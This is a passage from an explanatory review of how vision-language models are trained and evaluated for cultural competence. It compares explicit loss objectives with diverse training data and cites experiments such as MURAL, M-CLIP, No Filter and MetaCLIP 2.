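# Training vision-language models for cultural competence: explicit objectives or diverse data?

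## What is cultural competence in a vision-language model, and how are such models trained?

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that processes images and text together. Some match images to text, so that a typed description can retrieve the right photograph. Others write text about an image, such as a caption, an answer to a question or advice. Cultural competence is a model's ability to recognise, interpret and respond suitably to culturally specific content, for example a dish, a garment, a gesture or a wedding custom. Many papers call this "cultural awareness".

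People use vision-language models all over the world, but most of the research behind them concentrates on English, as Manea and Libovický (2025) note in *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey*. Developers who want more culturally competent models can gather more varied images and captions. They can also try to change the training objective so that it rewards cultural competence directly. Gathering data is laborious but straightforward, whereas it is far less obvious how to design such an objective.

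*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well models judge behaviour by local norms, uses the example of a guest at a celebration in Japan who gives a ceramic plate painted with four koi. The gift is offensive because a Japanese word for "four", *shi*, sounds the same as the word for "death". A plate with three koi would carry no special meaning.

To handle this picture well, a model needs three separate abilities: recognition, interpretation and suitable response. It has to see a plate and four fish. It has to know that in Japan the number four is associated with death. And it has to raise the problem even if the guest uploads a photo and asks only which wrapping paper would go with it.

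### How the three abilities come apart

A vision-language model can appear to interpret an image when it has only recognized what is in it. *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that labels a photograph "Torch Festival" because fire and crowds tend to go with that label, without grasping what the festival means to the Yi, an ethnic group in China. *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models* (Yadav, Tilton and colleagues, 2025) traces this distinction between recognition and interpretation to the French critic Roland Barthes, who separated what a picture literally shows from what viewers associate with it. For example, the same circle of thumb and forefinger means "OK" in the United States but is a serious insult in Turkey or Brazil.

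Yerukola and colleagues tried to measure how much of models' difficulty comes from perceiving images. They built 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries, with the images in each pair differing in one culturally relevant detail, such as the number of fish. Given the country's name, a model classifies each image as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral, and it gets credit for a pair only if both answers are correct. Random guessing would score about 11%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 25.3%, and the average across twelve models was 18.5%.

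Adding a written description to each image raised the models' average to 27.5%. Replacing the image with the description raised it further, to 32.4%, and the best result without images was 45.3%, from GPT 5.2. So poor recognition explains part of the failure, but a larger part remains even when the models are told what the image shows. If anything, these figures overstate how well the models interpret what is shown, because a description like "a pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice" has already picked out the detail that matters.

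A smaller analysis supports the same conclusion. For *JMMMU* (2024), a Japanese test with questions from many academic subjects, researchers reviewed GPT-4o's mistakes on culture-specific questions. In more than half of them, the model had extracted the right information from the image but lacked the knowledge to use it. Misread images accounted for 30.8% of the mistakes. The analysis covers only one country and one model, which is now old.

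A suitable response is harder to define. In *Multimodal Cultural Safety*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote questions that seem harmless without the accompanying image. In one, a shopper looking for a gift for a baby's hundred-day banquet in China uploads a photo of household goods and asks whether any would be suitable. The photo includes clocks, and giving a clock in China calls to mind a phrase about sending someone off at the end of their life. GPT-4o graded the answers on several criteria, including whether they showed awareness of the norm and whether their advice followed it.

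Pangea-7B, an open model trained on a large amount of multicultural data, does well on quizzes about cultural facts but scored zero on every measure in the harder part of this test. Qiu and colleagues take this to mean that exposure to cultural knowledge is not enough for culturally safe behaviour. That seems right, but this part of the test was developed from only 45 image-question pairs, and a zero for awareness could mean either that the model didn't know the norm or that it knew the norm and didn't mention it.

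A model can also give compliant advice without showing awareness of the norm. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, gave compliant advice in about 26% of its English answers on the easier part of the test but showed awareness of the norm in about 3%. The researchers checked by hand and found that it often had not recognised what was in the picture and had made bland suggestions that happened to offend nobody. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, the strongest model they tested, awareness and compliance had a correlation of about 0.96 across countries. A capable model therefore seems to struggle mostly with noticing an unmentioned norm, and usually gives decent advice once it has noticed.

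### Matching images and text: the contrastive loss

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, in many small steps that each reduce a quantity called the loss. Training is therefore directed at improving only what affects the loss.

The best-known matching model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and lower the more they diverge. Training takes a batch of $N$ matching pairs and computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every text $j$. The contrastive loss is then

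$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right)$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability of matching image $i$ to its own caption among all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability of matching caption $i$ to its own image. The temperature $\tau$ is a small positive number that sharpens the differences between similarities.

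Suppose a batch holds three pairs, with these similarities:

| | "a plate with four koi" | "a bowl of noodle soup" | "a dog on the grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of the plate | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| photo of the soup | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| photo of the dog | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

With $\tau = 0.1$, the row for the plate becomes $e^3 = 20.1$, $e^2 = 7.4$ and $e^1 = 2.7$, which add up to 30.2. The right caption gets a probability of 20.1/30.2, or 0.67, whose negative logarithm is 0.41. The same calculation gives 0.35 for the soup and 0.17 for the dog, and the average of the three is 0.31. Because the table is symmetric, going from captions to images gives the same number, so $L = 0.31$. A model that gave all nine pairs the same similarity would have a loss of $\log 3$, about 1.10, and a perfect one would have a loss close to 0.

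To bring 0.31 down to zero, the model has to tell a plate from a soup and a dog. It does not have to count the fish, since no other caption in the batch mentions three koi. In a much larger batch it might have to count, but connecting four with death would still not help unless someone on the web had written a caption that makes the connection. The formula would treat such a caption like any other.

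Other encoders modify this training method. SigLIP, from 2023, replaces the normalisation over the batch with a sigmoid function, which takes less computation. Several models add tasks such as filling in hidden words, reconstructing hidden parts of the image, or deciding whether a caption belongs to a picture. All of these objectives train a model either to match images with text or to fill in missing parts of one of them.

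### Writing about images: the next-word loss

Generative models have a different construction. Vo (2026), in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides them into three components: a visual encoder that turns the image into a series of vectors, a language model that does the writing, and a connecting mechanism that lets the language model draw on the vectors. The language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a reference text with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and an image with vectors $v$, the next-word loss is

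$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, v)$$

Each token in the reference text adds more to the loss when the model assigns it a lower probability, given the image and the text so far. If the reference caption is "a plate with four koi" and the model gives "four" a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.11. "Four" has the same weight in the sum as "plate" or "with". If the reference text is "a lovely gift for any occasion", the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write exactly that, whether for a guest in Japan or for anyone else.

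After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, in which they train the model further on requests about images paired with good answers. They use the same loss, but usually compute it only on the words of the answer. The model can learn about culture at this stage if the people or models who write the answers include cultural information.

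Every symbol in the two formulas stands for an image, a text, a similarity, a probability or a training setting, and none stands for a culture, a norm or an audience. Manea and Libovický, who reviewed 33 multilingual models, write that there is no work on culturally aware training objectives. Models still learn cultural facts from these losses, because they have to predict words like *rangoli* and *feijoada* just as they predict any others. Which facts they learn depends on what people happened to photograph and write down.

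### Training a finished model further

Most attempts to improve cultural competence start from a model that someone else has already trained. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on example inputs paired with desired outputs, using the ordinary next-word loss. Instruction tuning is its most familiar form. For instance, Yerukola and colleagues gave the model an image and a question about whether the behaviour shown is acceptable in a named country, and trained it to write an explanation followed by a verdict.

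LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of weights trained during fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights, trains two thin matrices for each large weight matrix it adapts, and adds their product to the frozen weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the shorter dimension of the thin matrices) of 16, this means training about 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million.

Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse. The usual method in this field is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. Qiu and colleagues paired a culturally safe answer with one that had a deliberate fault, such as advice that breaks a cultural norm.

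An ablation is an experiment that removes one component and keeps the rest, to find out what that component contributes. For example, if a model scores higher on questions about Indonesia after training on thousands of Indonesian multiple-choice questions, the gain might come from what it learned about Indonesia or from practice with multiple choice. Only a comparison run that keeps the multiple-choice format but removes the Indonesian content can separate the two.

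### What researchers use in place of culture

Yadav and colleagues define culture broadly as the learned behaviours and symbolic systems that shape how people live together. Culture in this sense can't be recorded directly in a dataset, so researchers use proxies. In a 2024 review of 90 papers on text-only models, cited by Manea and Libovický, Adilazuarda and colleagues sorted these proxies into demographic ones (region, language, ethnicity, religion) and semantic ones (food, drink, emotions, values), and found that the demographic ones dominated.

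Work on images usually groups cultures by country, because photographs often come with a location and annotators can say where they grew up. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Awal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) explicitly uses country as a proxy for cultural group. Its eleven countries were chosen to cover different cultural zones of the World Values Survey, an international poll about beliefs, so values influenced the selection. Within each country, it divides culture by subject, and food accounts for 37.3% of the questions. Part of Qiu and colleagues' test uses norms that hold only in particular regions of a country.

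Language divides people more finely than country in some places and more coarsely in others. *Cultural awareness in AI* (2025), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), explains that the test set CVQA combines the two, as in Nigeria with Igbo. India appears with six languages, and Spanish with seven countries. This is better than using country alone, but it still gives a Lagos banker and an Igbo farmer the same label if they share a language.

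Five test sets recur in this research. They require a model to name an object, answer true or false, or give a short answer, but never to give advice. They therefore test recognition and interpretation, but barely test suitable response.

- Dollar Street holds 38,479 photographs of everyday household items in homes around the world, and tests whether a model can recognise them.
- GeoDE holds about 62,000 photographs of 40 kinds of common object, which people in six world regions took for the purpose.
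- MaRVL asks whether a statement about a pair of images is true, with images and statements from speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish; Awal and colleagues count 5,670 questions.
- CVQA has more than 10,000 questions in 39 country-language pairs, in the local language and in English, mostly as a choice among four answers. The instructions for *CVQA* (2024) told the question writers that nobody should be able to answer without looking at the image.
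- CulturalVQA, the test set of Awal and colleagues, has 2,378 questions about 2,328 images from 11 countries. The model has to produce the answer itself, and about 44% of the questions concern rituals and traditions.

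## Why is there an objective for language neutrality but, it is said, none for culture?

Manea and Libovický contrast culture, for which they say no training objective exists, with language neutrality. A language-neutral model gives the same representation or answer for the same content whatever the language. For instance, a photo of the Eiffel Tower shows the Eiffel Tower whether the caption is in Czech or Swahili. Cultural competence can require the representation or answer to differ. In their example, a family meal might suggest turkey and pie to an American and miso soup to someone in Japan.

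They argue that developers can train for neutrality because they can measure it as the similarity between a model's representations of a sentence and its translation, which training can directly increase. Culture has no such measure, they say, because the right interpretation depends on context and differs between communities. They therefore conclude that "cultural diversity must always come from diverse training data". Testing also favors neutrality, as about two-thirds of the 23 benchmarks they reviewed mainly check whether a model treats translations alike.

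Their evidence does not fully support the word "always." A review of existing models can show that nobody has built an objective for culture, but not that it can't be done, and they themselves call it an open problem and suggest ways to solve it. The review also covers only 33 multilingual models and leaves out video models, image generators and models without open weights. It does not include GIVL or CultureCLIP, which both appear to have cultural relations in their losses. Because large commercial developers disclose little about their training data, it is hard to check where their models' cultural knowledge comes from.

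### How developers train for neutrality

MURAL is a Google encoder that matches images with text in more than 100 languages. It extends ALIGN, an earlier Google model that learned from 1.8 billion web images and their descriptions with a contrastive loss like CLIP's. Over half of those descriptions are in English, and a fifth of the languages account for 95% of them, so ALIGN had little to learn from in most languages. To make up for this, Jain, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, added 6 billion pairs of sentences that are translations of each other. (The survey states that machine translation produced these pairs, but they come from a collection mined from the web.)

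MURAL's training combines two tasks. The first is the same image-text matching as in CLIP. In the second, the same text encoder turns sentences and their translations into vectors, and the model has to match each sentence to its own translation among all the translations in the batch. The total loss is

$$L = w_{i2t}\,(L_{i2t} + L_{t2i}) + w_{t2t}\,(L_{r2l} + L_{l2r})$$

The first bracket contains the image-to-text and text-to-image losses. The second contains the losses for matching the left-hand sentence in each translation pair to the right-hand one, and vice versa. The weights $w$ set the balance, and Jain and colleagues gave the image-text losses more weight because image search was their main purpose.

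The second bracket helped most where image captions were scarce. On a test with the same photographs captioned in four languages, the model's average rate of finding the right match rose from 47.9% to 64.6% in Czech and fell from 83.3% to 82.4% in English. On Wikipedia images, the rate rose from 8.9% to 21.4% in Belarusian.

Language neutrality can also come from data, without a special loss, provided that the data include translations. Jain and colleagues also trained ALIGN with its ordinary loss on English captions machine-translated into other languages, and this version reached 68.2% in Czech, higher than MURAL's score.

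The survey's other clear case is a model it calls mCLIP. Its developers, Carlsson, Eisen and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-lingual and Multilingual CLIP*, call it M-CLIP. They used teacher-student distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another:

1. CLIP's English text encoder, the teacher, turns an English caption into a vector $T$. Its weights stay fixed.
2. A translation system translates the caption into one of 68 languages.
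3. A multilingual language model, the student, turns the translation into a vector $S$.
4. Training adjusts the student to reduce the mean squared error between the two vectors.

For vectors with $d$ numbers each, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}(T_k - S_k)^2$$

If the teacher's vector for "a family meal" were (0.8, 0.6) and the student's vector for the Japanese translation were (0.6, 0.8), the loss would be 0.04. The loss reaches zero only when the two vectors are identical. This training needs no images. Afterwards, the student replaces CLIP's English text encoder.

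This works well with little training, about 3.4 million samples compared with 12.8 billion for CLIP. Given Korean captions, one version of CLIP put the right photograph in its top ten 1.8% of the time, and M-CLIP did so 85.1% of the time. Results for English captions hardly changed. Researchers have since built several variants. *uCLIP* (2025), itself a method for adding languages efficiently, describes one of them, NLLB-CLIP, as fitting translated captions to the vectors of the images.

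A perfect student's vector for the Japanese phrase would equal CLIP's vector for "a family meal", so both would have the same similarity to every photograph. A search in Japanese would then return the same photographs in the same order as a search in English. If a Thanksgiving table came first for the American user, it would come first for the Japanese user too. MURAL is less strict, because its first bracket still includes captions that Japanese speakers wrote for their own pictures, and these can move the Japanese vector away from the English one.

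Both objectives depend on a large supply of right answers that are easy to collect. Any sentence and its translation form a matching pair, and developers can collect billions of such pairs. They have no comparable supply of statements about culture, such as that four koi are an unlucky gift in Japan while three are fine. Developers could write a loss that uses such statements, but collecting enough of them and deciding whose version of each is right would be much harder.

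### One image, two right answers

Suppose a model sees a photo of the thumb-and-forefinger circle and has to say what the gesture means. Answer A is "OK", as in the United States, and answer B is "an insult", as in Turkey. In the training data, 90% of the examples with this image come from Americans, and nothing in the input shows who is asking. If the model gives A the probability $p$ and B the probability $1-p$, its average loss is

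$$L(p) = -0.9\log p - 0.1\log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest where $0.9/p = 0.1/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.9$. The model then matches the proportions in its data exactly, so further training on those data won't improve it. Every Turkish user will get the answer that the gesture means "OK" if the model always gives its most likely answer, and one American in ten will get the answer that it is an insult if the model samples answers according to their probabilities.

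More diverse data would not solve this problem. With equal numbers of American and Turkish examples, the best $p$ is 0.5, so the model can do no better than chance. The lowest achievable loss rises from 0.33 to 0.69.

Now add the country to the input. The model can learn one probability for Americans and another for Turks, and the loss becomes

$$L = -0.9\log p(A \mid \text{US}) - 0.1\log p(B \mid \text{Turkey})$$

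This falls to zero when both probabilities are 1. The loss function and the examples are the same as before, with only a label added.

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, ran an experiment of this kind with text-only models. A typical model gives September as the start of the school year, which is wrong for Australia or Japan. The researchers trained models from scratch on English-language news, either as plain text or with each article's web address, country and continent written at the top, and kept everything else the same. They then posed 1,700 questions whose answer differs between two countries, and counted how often a model preferred the locally correct answer for both.

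Without the country in the prompt, the score had to be zero, because the two versions of each question were identical. With the country in the prompt, the larger model trained on plain text scored 21.4%, and the one trained with labels scored 24.1%. Labels in training helped, but most of the improvement came from naming the country in the prompt. Both scores are far below the perfect score in the gesture example, perhaps because these models had only 3 billion weights and had to learn each fact from scattered news articles.

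Larger models often contain local knowledge that doesn't appear in their answers unless the prompt calls for it. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, answered orange. When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. Across seven language models, accuracy was usually at least 10 percentage points higher on English questions that named the user's country than on local-language questions that didn't. Even one local word, such as the name of a dish, closed much of the gap. But when the prompt named the country, the stories the models wrote were more alike and more stereotyped.

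The language of a question is also a rough label for its culture. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared roughly 80 language models in 13 places and found that, after correcting for a model's general skill in each language, local languages gave better access to local knowledge in nearly every setting. A neutrality objective works against this cue. If a question has identical vectors in Turkish and English, the model can't use the language to infer which culture the question is about.

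Labels can't replace data, however. When Mukherjee and colleagues left a continent out of the training data, their models were worse at predicting news from that continent, with or without labels. *MELLA* (2025) similarly argues that a vision-language model can learn to produce fluent text in a language from translated captions and still fail to identify the things in local photographs. To identify them, it needs pictures paired with descriptions by people who live there.

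Whether a model needs data, a label or a different loss depends on how it fails. It needs data if it has never seen the Turkish meaning of the gesture, and a label if it has seen both meanings but can't tell which applies. A different loss can help when the model has the data and the label but still behaves badly. For example, the guest with the plate of koi asks only about wrapping paper, and the next-word loss trains the model to add a warning only if the reference answer includes one. Even then, it penalises a good warning that is worded differently.

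### Does neutrality erase cultural differences?

Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, offer a helpful way to separate the two goals. They write a model's answer as $M(u, x, l)$, where $u$ is what the model has been told about the user, $x$ is the question and $l$ is its language. Neutrality then requires

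$$M(u, x, l_1) = M(u, x, l_2)$$

In the same notation, cultural competence requires $M(u_1, x, l) \neq M(u_2, x, l)$ whenever the right answer differs between two users. A model can satisfy both this requirement and language neutrality. If a British user asks about a famous writer, Shakespeare is a sensible answer in both English and Spanish, and a model that switches to Cervantes in Spanish has failed to use the information it has about the user. The goals conflict only when $u$ is missing and the model has to infer it from $l$.

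Most people don't state their nationality when they ask a question, so the language is often the only hint of their culture. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, tested this situation by applying four methods that bring languages closer together to Google's Gemma 3 12B, using only text. They measured the benefit with academic questions that have the same answer everywhere, and the loss with BLEnD, a test about everyday life in different countries, from which they removed the countries' names so that only the language hinted at the culture.

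Averaged over six languages, all four methods raised the academic score and lowered the cultural score. A preference-tuning method called CLO gained 1.9 points on the academic questions and lost 3.4 on the cultural ones. A method with a contrastive loss on translations, much like MURAL's, gained 2.3 points on the academic questions but was among the more damaging to cultural answers. As training went on, the models increasingly gave British or American answers to questions in other languages.

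Some of this damage probably comes from the data rather than the pursuit of neutrality. One of the four methods was plain instruction tuning on 6,000 English examples translated into the other languages. It had no loss term for neutrality but still lowered the cultural score, though less than the other three methods did. A comparison with examples originally written in those languages would have helped to separate the two causes.

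Some of the knowledge also remained. Han and colleagues computed how a model's internal activity differs when a question names the country, and added that difference to the activity of the instruction-tuned model. This raised its cultural score from 46.9% to 48.1%. The models with the strongest alignment recovered less, so Han and colleagues conclude that some cultural nuance is lost for good. However, the nuance may still be there and this technique may be unable to recover it.

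A later and broader comparison, *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found less harm. It trained three language models to agree across languages on questions with universal answers, then tested them on cultural questions. The two main training methods caused no systematic loss when the models chose from fixed answer options. When the models wrote their own answers to BLEnD questions that didn't name a country, accuracy sometimes fell, by at most 4.3 points and mostly in languages other than English.

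This is only partly reassuring, because the training hardly changed the answers to cultural questions and so had little chance to harm them. The most reliable method raised agreement by up to 20 points on the kind of questions it was trained on, but by no more than 4 points on the cultural questions with fixed options. Still, the result suggests a practical compromise in which developers enforce agreement on questions like the boiling point of water but not on questions like tipping in restaurants.

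Resck and colleagues did train on cultural questions. They asked each model the same everyday question in eight languages, took the most common answer, and used DPO to make the model prefer it in every language. Agreement between languages rose in all three models. Two of them kept most of their cultural knowledge, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 7.8 points on countries included in the training. Its accuracy at following the user's stated nationality also fell, from 49.9% to 43.1%. A softer version of the method recovered most of both losses.

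Agreement across languages is a weak target for culture, because a model that gives a Mexican user the American answer in all eight languages is perfectly consistent. Resck and colleagues therefore recommend training for agreement only where the user's background is explicit, and advise developers to check afterwards which countries the answers favour. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) is more optimistic and proposes using a model's answers in its stronger languages to teach it cultural knowledge in its weaker ones. This makes sense if the model knows a Korean custom better in English than in Korean, but it could also spread mistakes from English to other languages.

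All these experiments used text without images. The risk seems greater for an encoder like M-CLIP, which has no separate input for information about the user, so any information about their culture has to be in the caption or the search phrase.

### Four grades of explicitness

Whether an objective for culture exists depends partly on what counts as one. Methods for improving cultural competence fall into four grades, from the least explicit to the most:

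- **Ordinary loss on diverse data.** Developers gather images and captions from more places and train as usual.
- **Ordinary loss on data built to teach culture.** People or models write examples that explain the norm, often naming the country. The formula stays the same, but the reference texts now contain the cultural knowledge.
- **A loss term defined by cultural relations.** The formula uses a relation such as "these two dishes play the same role in different cultures" or "these two garments look alike but mean different things".
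- **A reward for appropriate behaviour.** The model writes its own answer, and training favours answers that suit the culture, however they are worded. Preference tuning belongs here when one answer is better than the other for cultural reasons.

An explicit cultural objective is a loss term, training label or reward whose value depends on a cultural relation or on cultural appropriateness, not only on whether a text fits an image. Diverse data alone don't meet this definition, but purpose-built data can. The verdict "unacceptable in Japan" qualifies because it is a cultural judgement, even if the model learns it through the next-word loss. A caption that explains a festival doesn't qualify, because it is still a text that fits an image. Adding the user's country to the input doesn't make an objective explicit either, because training still scores the answer in the same way.

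Manea and Libovický suggest three directions for future work. The first is to have models generate text for a specified culture, which is the remedy in the gesture example and needs no new loss. The second is a contrastive objective, which would add a loss term that pulls culturally similar concepts together and pushes culturally distinct ones apart. The third is to collect images by region with enough information about their origin, which would improve the data and labels. They do not propose a reward for appropriate behaviour, but they call for automatic measures of cultural appropriateness that agree with human judgement, which a reward would need.

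## How much cultural knowledge does diverse data supply on its own?

The strongest evidence for relying on data comes from experiments that keep the loss fixed and change only the images and captions. If a model then recognises more of the world's landmarks and household goods, the improvement must come from the data. Google and Meta have run several such experiments on image-text encoders. The evidence for generative models is much weaker, because the developers of the best ones don't disclose what they trained on.

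### Removing the English filter

Developers of early encoders usually discarded web images whose text wasn't in English, which raised scores on popular tests. To find out what harm this did, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained SigLIP encoders in *No Filter* on three versions of WebLI, Google's private collection of image-text pairs from the web. One version kept only pairs with English text. A global version kept all languages. A translated version kept the same pairs as the global one but machine-translated all the text into English.

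Every model saw 10 billion pairs, so the English-only models got as much training as the others. The researchers trained three models on each version from different random starts, to see how much the scores vary by chance. In most tests, the model compared a photo's vector with each possible label's vector and picked the most similar label. This is called zero-shot classification, because the model gets no training on the test's labels.

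| Test | English-only | Global | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.84% | 46.18% | 49.46% |
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 48.52% | 48.82% | 49.96% |
| Common objects (GeoDE) | 91.82% | 92.00% | 92.84% |
| Concepts from MaRVL | 68.30% | 69.09% | 69.96% |
| ImageNet, a standard object test | 70.36% | 66.81% | 68.23% |
| COCO, finding a photo's caption | 59.28% | 55.81% | 54.00% |

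Models trained on the translated data scored higher than English-only models on the first four tests and lower on the last two, whose photographs are mostly Western. The largest gain was on landmarks. English-only models tended to mistake foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada.

The gain on household items was small overall and came mostly from items in poorer homes. The English-only models recognised 62.4% of items from the richest homes in Dollar Street and 29.9% of items from homes living on less than $200 a month. Training on the translated data narrowed this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points.

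More than half of the gain on landmarks came from translating the captions, since the untranslated global data reached only 46.18%. On household items, the untranslated data made almost no difference. Translation probably helped because the test labels are in English, and a model that learned a building's name from Persian captions may not connect it with the English name.

Pouget and colleagues also tested the image encoder without the text encoder. They froze the image encoder, trained a simple linear classifier on up to 25 photos from each country, and had it predict where other photos came from. On GeoDE, the models differed considerably more on this test. The classifier named the right country for 23.2% of photos with the English-only encoder, 37.1% with the global one and 36.5% with the translated one. The image encoder therefore learned about as much from captions in their original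 languages as from translations.

This test, called geo-localization, shows that the encoder picks up regional differences in how things look. It is weaker evidence of cultural knowledge, because a classifier can also recognise a country by its vegetation, road markings or electrical sockets.

Translation helps only if it brings in new images. *WAON* (2025), which introduces a large collection of Japanese images and captions, fine-tuned encoders for Japanese culture and found that native Japanese data helped, while English captions translated into Japanese made the models worse. Those translated captions were still attached to images from the English-language web, whereas Google's translated data contained photographs from all over the world with English names attached.

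### Can a model keep its ImageNet score?

Developers who care about ImageNet might hesitate to give up two points, so Pouget and colleagues trained some models on one dataset and switched to the other partway through. The table shows models that spent five-sixths of their training on translated global data and one-sixth on English-only data. It also shows one model trained throughout on a mix of one-sixth translated global data and five-sixths English-only data.

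| Training | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English-only throughout | 43.84% | 70.36% |
| Global first, then English | 45.91% | 70.33% |
| English first, then global | 49.81% | 67.92% |
| Mixed, five parts English to one part global | 46.43% | 70.28% |

Pouget and colleagues recommend training on global data first, because this improves landmark recognition without meaningfully lowering the ImageNet score. The dataset used last has most of the influence on the results. When global data comes last, the model recognises more landmarks, but its ImageNet score falls to about the level of a model trained only on global data.

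Mixing works about as well as switching, but a developer who already has a global model would have to retrain from scratch. In Google's set-up, that took more than 12 times as much training as a short round of fine-tuning. Small differences between these runs mean little because the landmark test has only 1,542 photos, so one percentage point is about 15 photos.

### From 10 billion pairs to 100 billion

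If variety helps, a larger sample of the web should help too, because it contains more rare things. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, collected 100 billion image-text pairs without filtering for quality or language. They trained SigLIP models on the full set and on random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs. Each model was trained on 100 billion examples in total, so the smaller subsets were repeated.

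Suppose one pair in a billion shows a particular harvest ritual. A model trained on the smallest dataset would see about one such pair, repeated 100 times, while a model trained on the largest would see about 100 different pairs once each. The second model has a much better chance of learning what photographs of the ritual have in common.

These are the results for the largest of the three model sizes, as accuracies:

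| Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a household photo comes from | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Which country a GeoDE photo comes from | 43.1% | 49.8% | 52.4% |
| Landmarks | 51.9% | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| Household items | 50.0% | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| COCO, finding a photo's caption | 51.4% | 58.0% | 57.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that increasing the data from 10 to 100 billion pairs does little for Western-centred tests but brings significant gains in cultural diversity. The p-values support this, at 0.002 for the cultural tests and 0.9 for the others. However, most of the cultural gain is in guessing where a photo was taken. Accuracy on landmarks and household items rose by just over one point, hardly more than on ImageNet.

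A larger random sample has the same proportions as a smaller one. In the largest model, the gap between income groups on Dollar Street was 32.2 points with 1 billion pairs and 32.1 points with 100 billion, though in the smallest model it shrank from 32.5 to 29.0. Pouget and colleagues achieved a larger reduction with far less data by changing which pairs the model saw.

Changing the proportions worked for languages too. Seven languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, together made up only 0.8% of the 100 billion pairs. When Wang and colleagues raised each to 1%, retrieval in those languages improved substantially, while scores in widely used languages fell slightly.

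### What quality filters remove

Many captions in web data are unrelated to their images, so developers often use a trained model to filter the pairs. They commonly compute the similarity of each image and its caption with CLIP and keep the highest-scoring pairs.

CLIP gives low scores both to wrong captions and to correct captions for things it hasn't learned to recognize. If its training data included very few examples of a *charpai*, a woven bed common in South Asia, it may reject a correctly labelled photo of one, which then gets left out of the next model's training data. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) makes the general point that using only the samples a model selects amounts to exploiting what that model has already learned.

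Wang and colleagues compared 5 billion English pairs selected by CLIP with 5 billion chosen at random. The selected pairs gave better results on Western-centred tests but worse results on cultural ones. A filter trained on multilingual web data also hurt cultural diversity, so training the filter on more diverse data doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

Filtering doesn't cancel the benefit of global data, though. Pouget and colleagues removed about 60% of their pairs with a filter trained on global data, and the translated version still beat the English-only version on landmarks and household items. In some cases developers may lose little by filtering less. *FineVision* (2025), which introduces an open collection for training generative models, found that selecting data by its own quality scores generally didn't improve performance.

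### Curation as a design decision

A developer who drops the English filter still has to deal with a web full of near-identical product photos. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCLIP 2*, describe how researchers at Meta and several universities built a worldwide dataset without using a trained model to judge quality:

1. They compiled a list of concepts for each language from Wikipedia and WordNet, a database of words and their meanings. The lists cover more than 300 languages.
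2. They identified the language of each caption and searched the caption for concepts on that language's list.
3. They counted how many captions mentioned each concept.
4. They kept every pair that mentioned a rare concept, and a random sample of those that mentioned only common ones.

A concept is rare if fewer than $t$ captions mention it. If $c$ captions mention a common concept, each has a $t/c$ probability of being selected for that concept. For example, with the threshold of 170,000 Meta had used for English, a concept with 1.7 million captions keeps about a tenth of them, while one with 5,000 keeps them all. For every other language, the researchers chose $t$ so that rare concepts accounted for 6% of all matches, as in English.

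The resulting dataset has about 5 billion pairs, of which about 2 billion are in English, according to a presentation of *MetaCLIP 2*. Chuang and colleagues trained the same kind of encoder on the English part and on the whole, with the ordinary contrastive loss:

| Training data | Landmarks | Household items | GeoDE objects | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 13 billion examples seen | 52.8% | 37.2% | 93.4% | 80.4% |
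| Worldwide, 13 billion seen | 65.8% | 37.2% | 94.3% | 79.5% |
| Worldwide, 29 billion seen | 69.0% | 37.9% | 93.4% | 81.3% |

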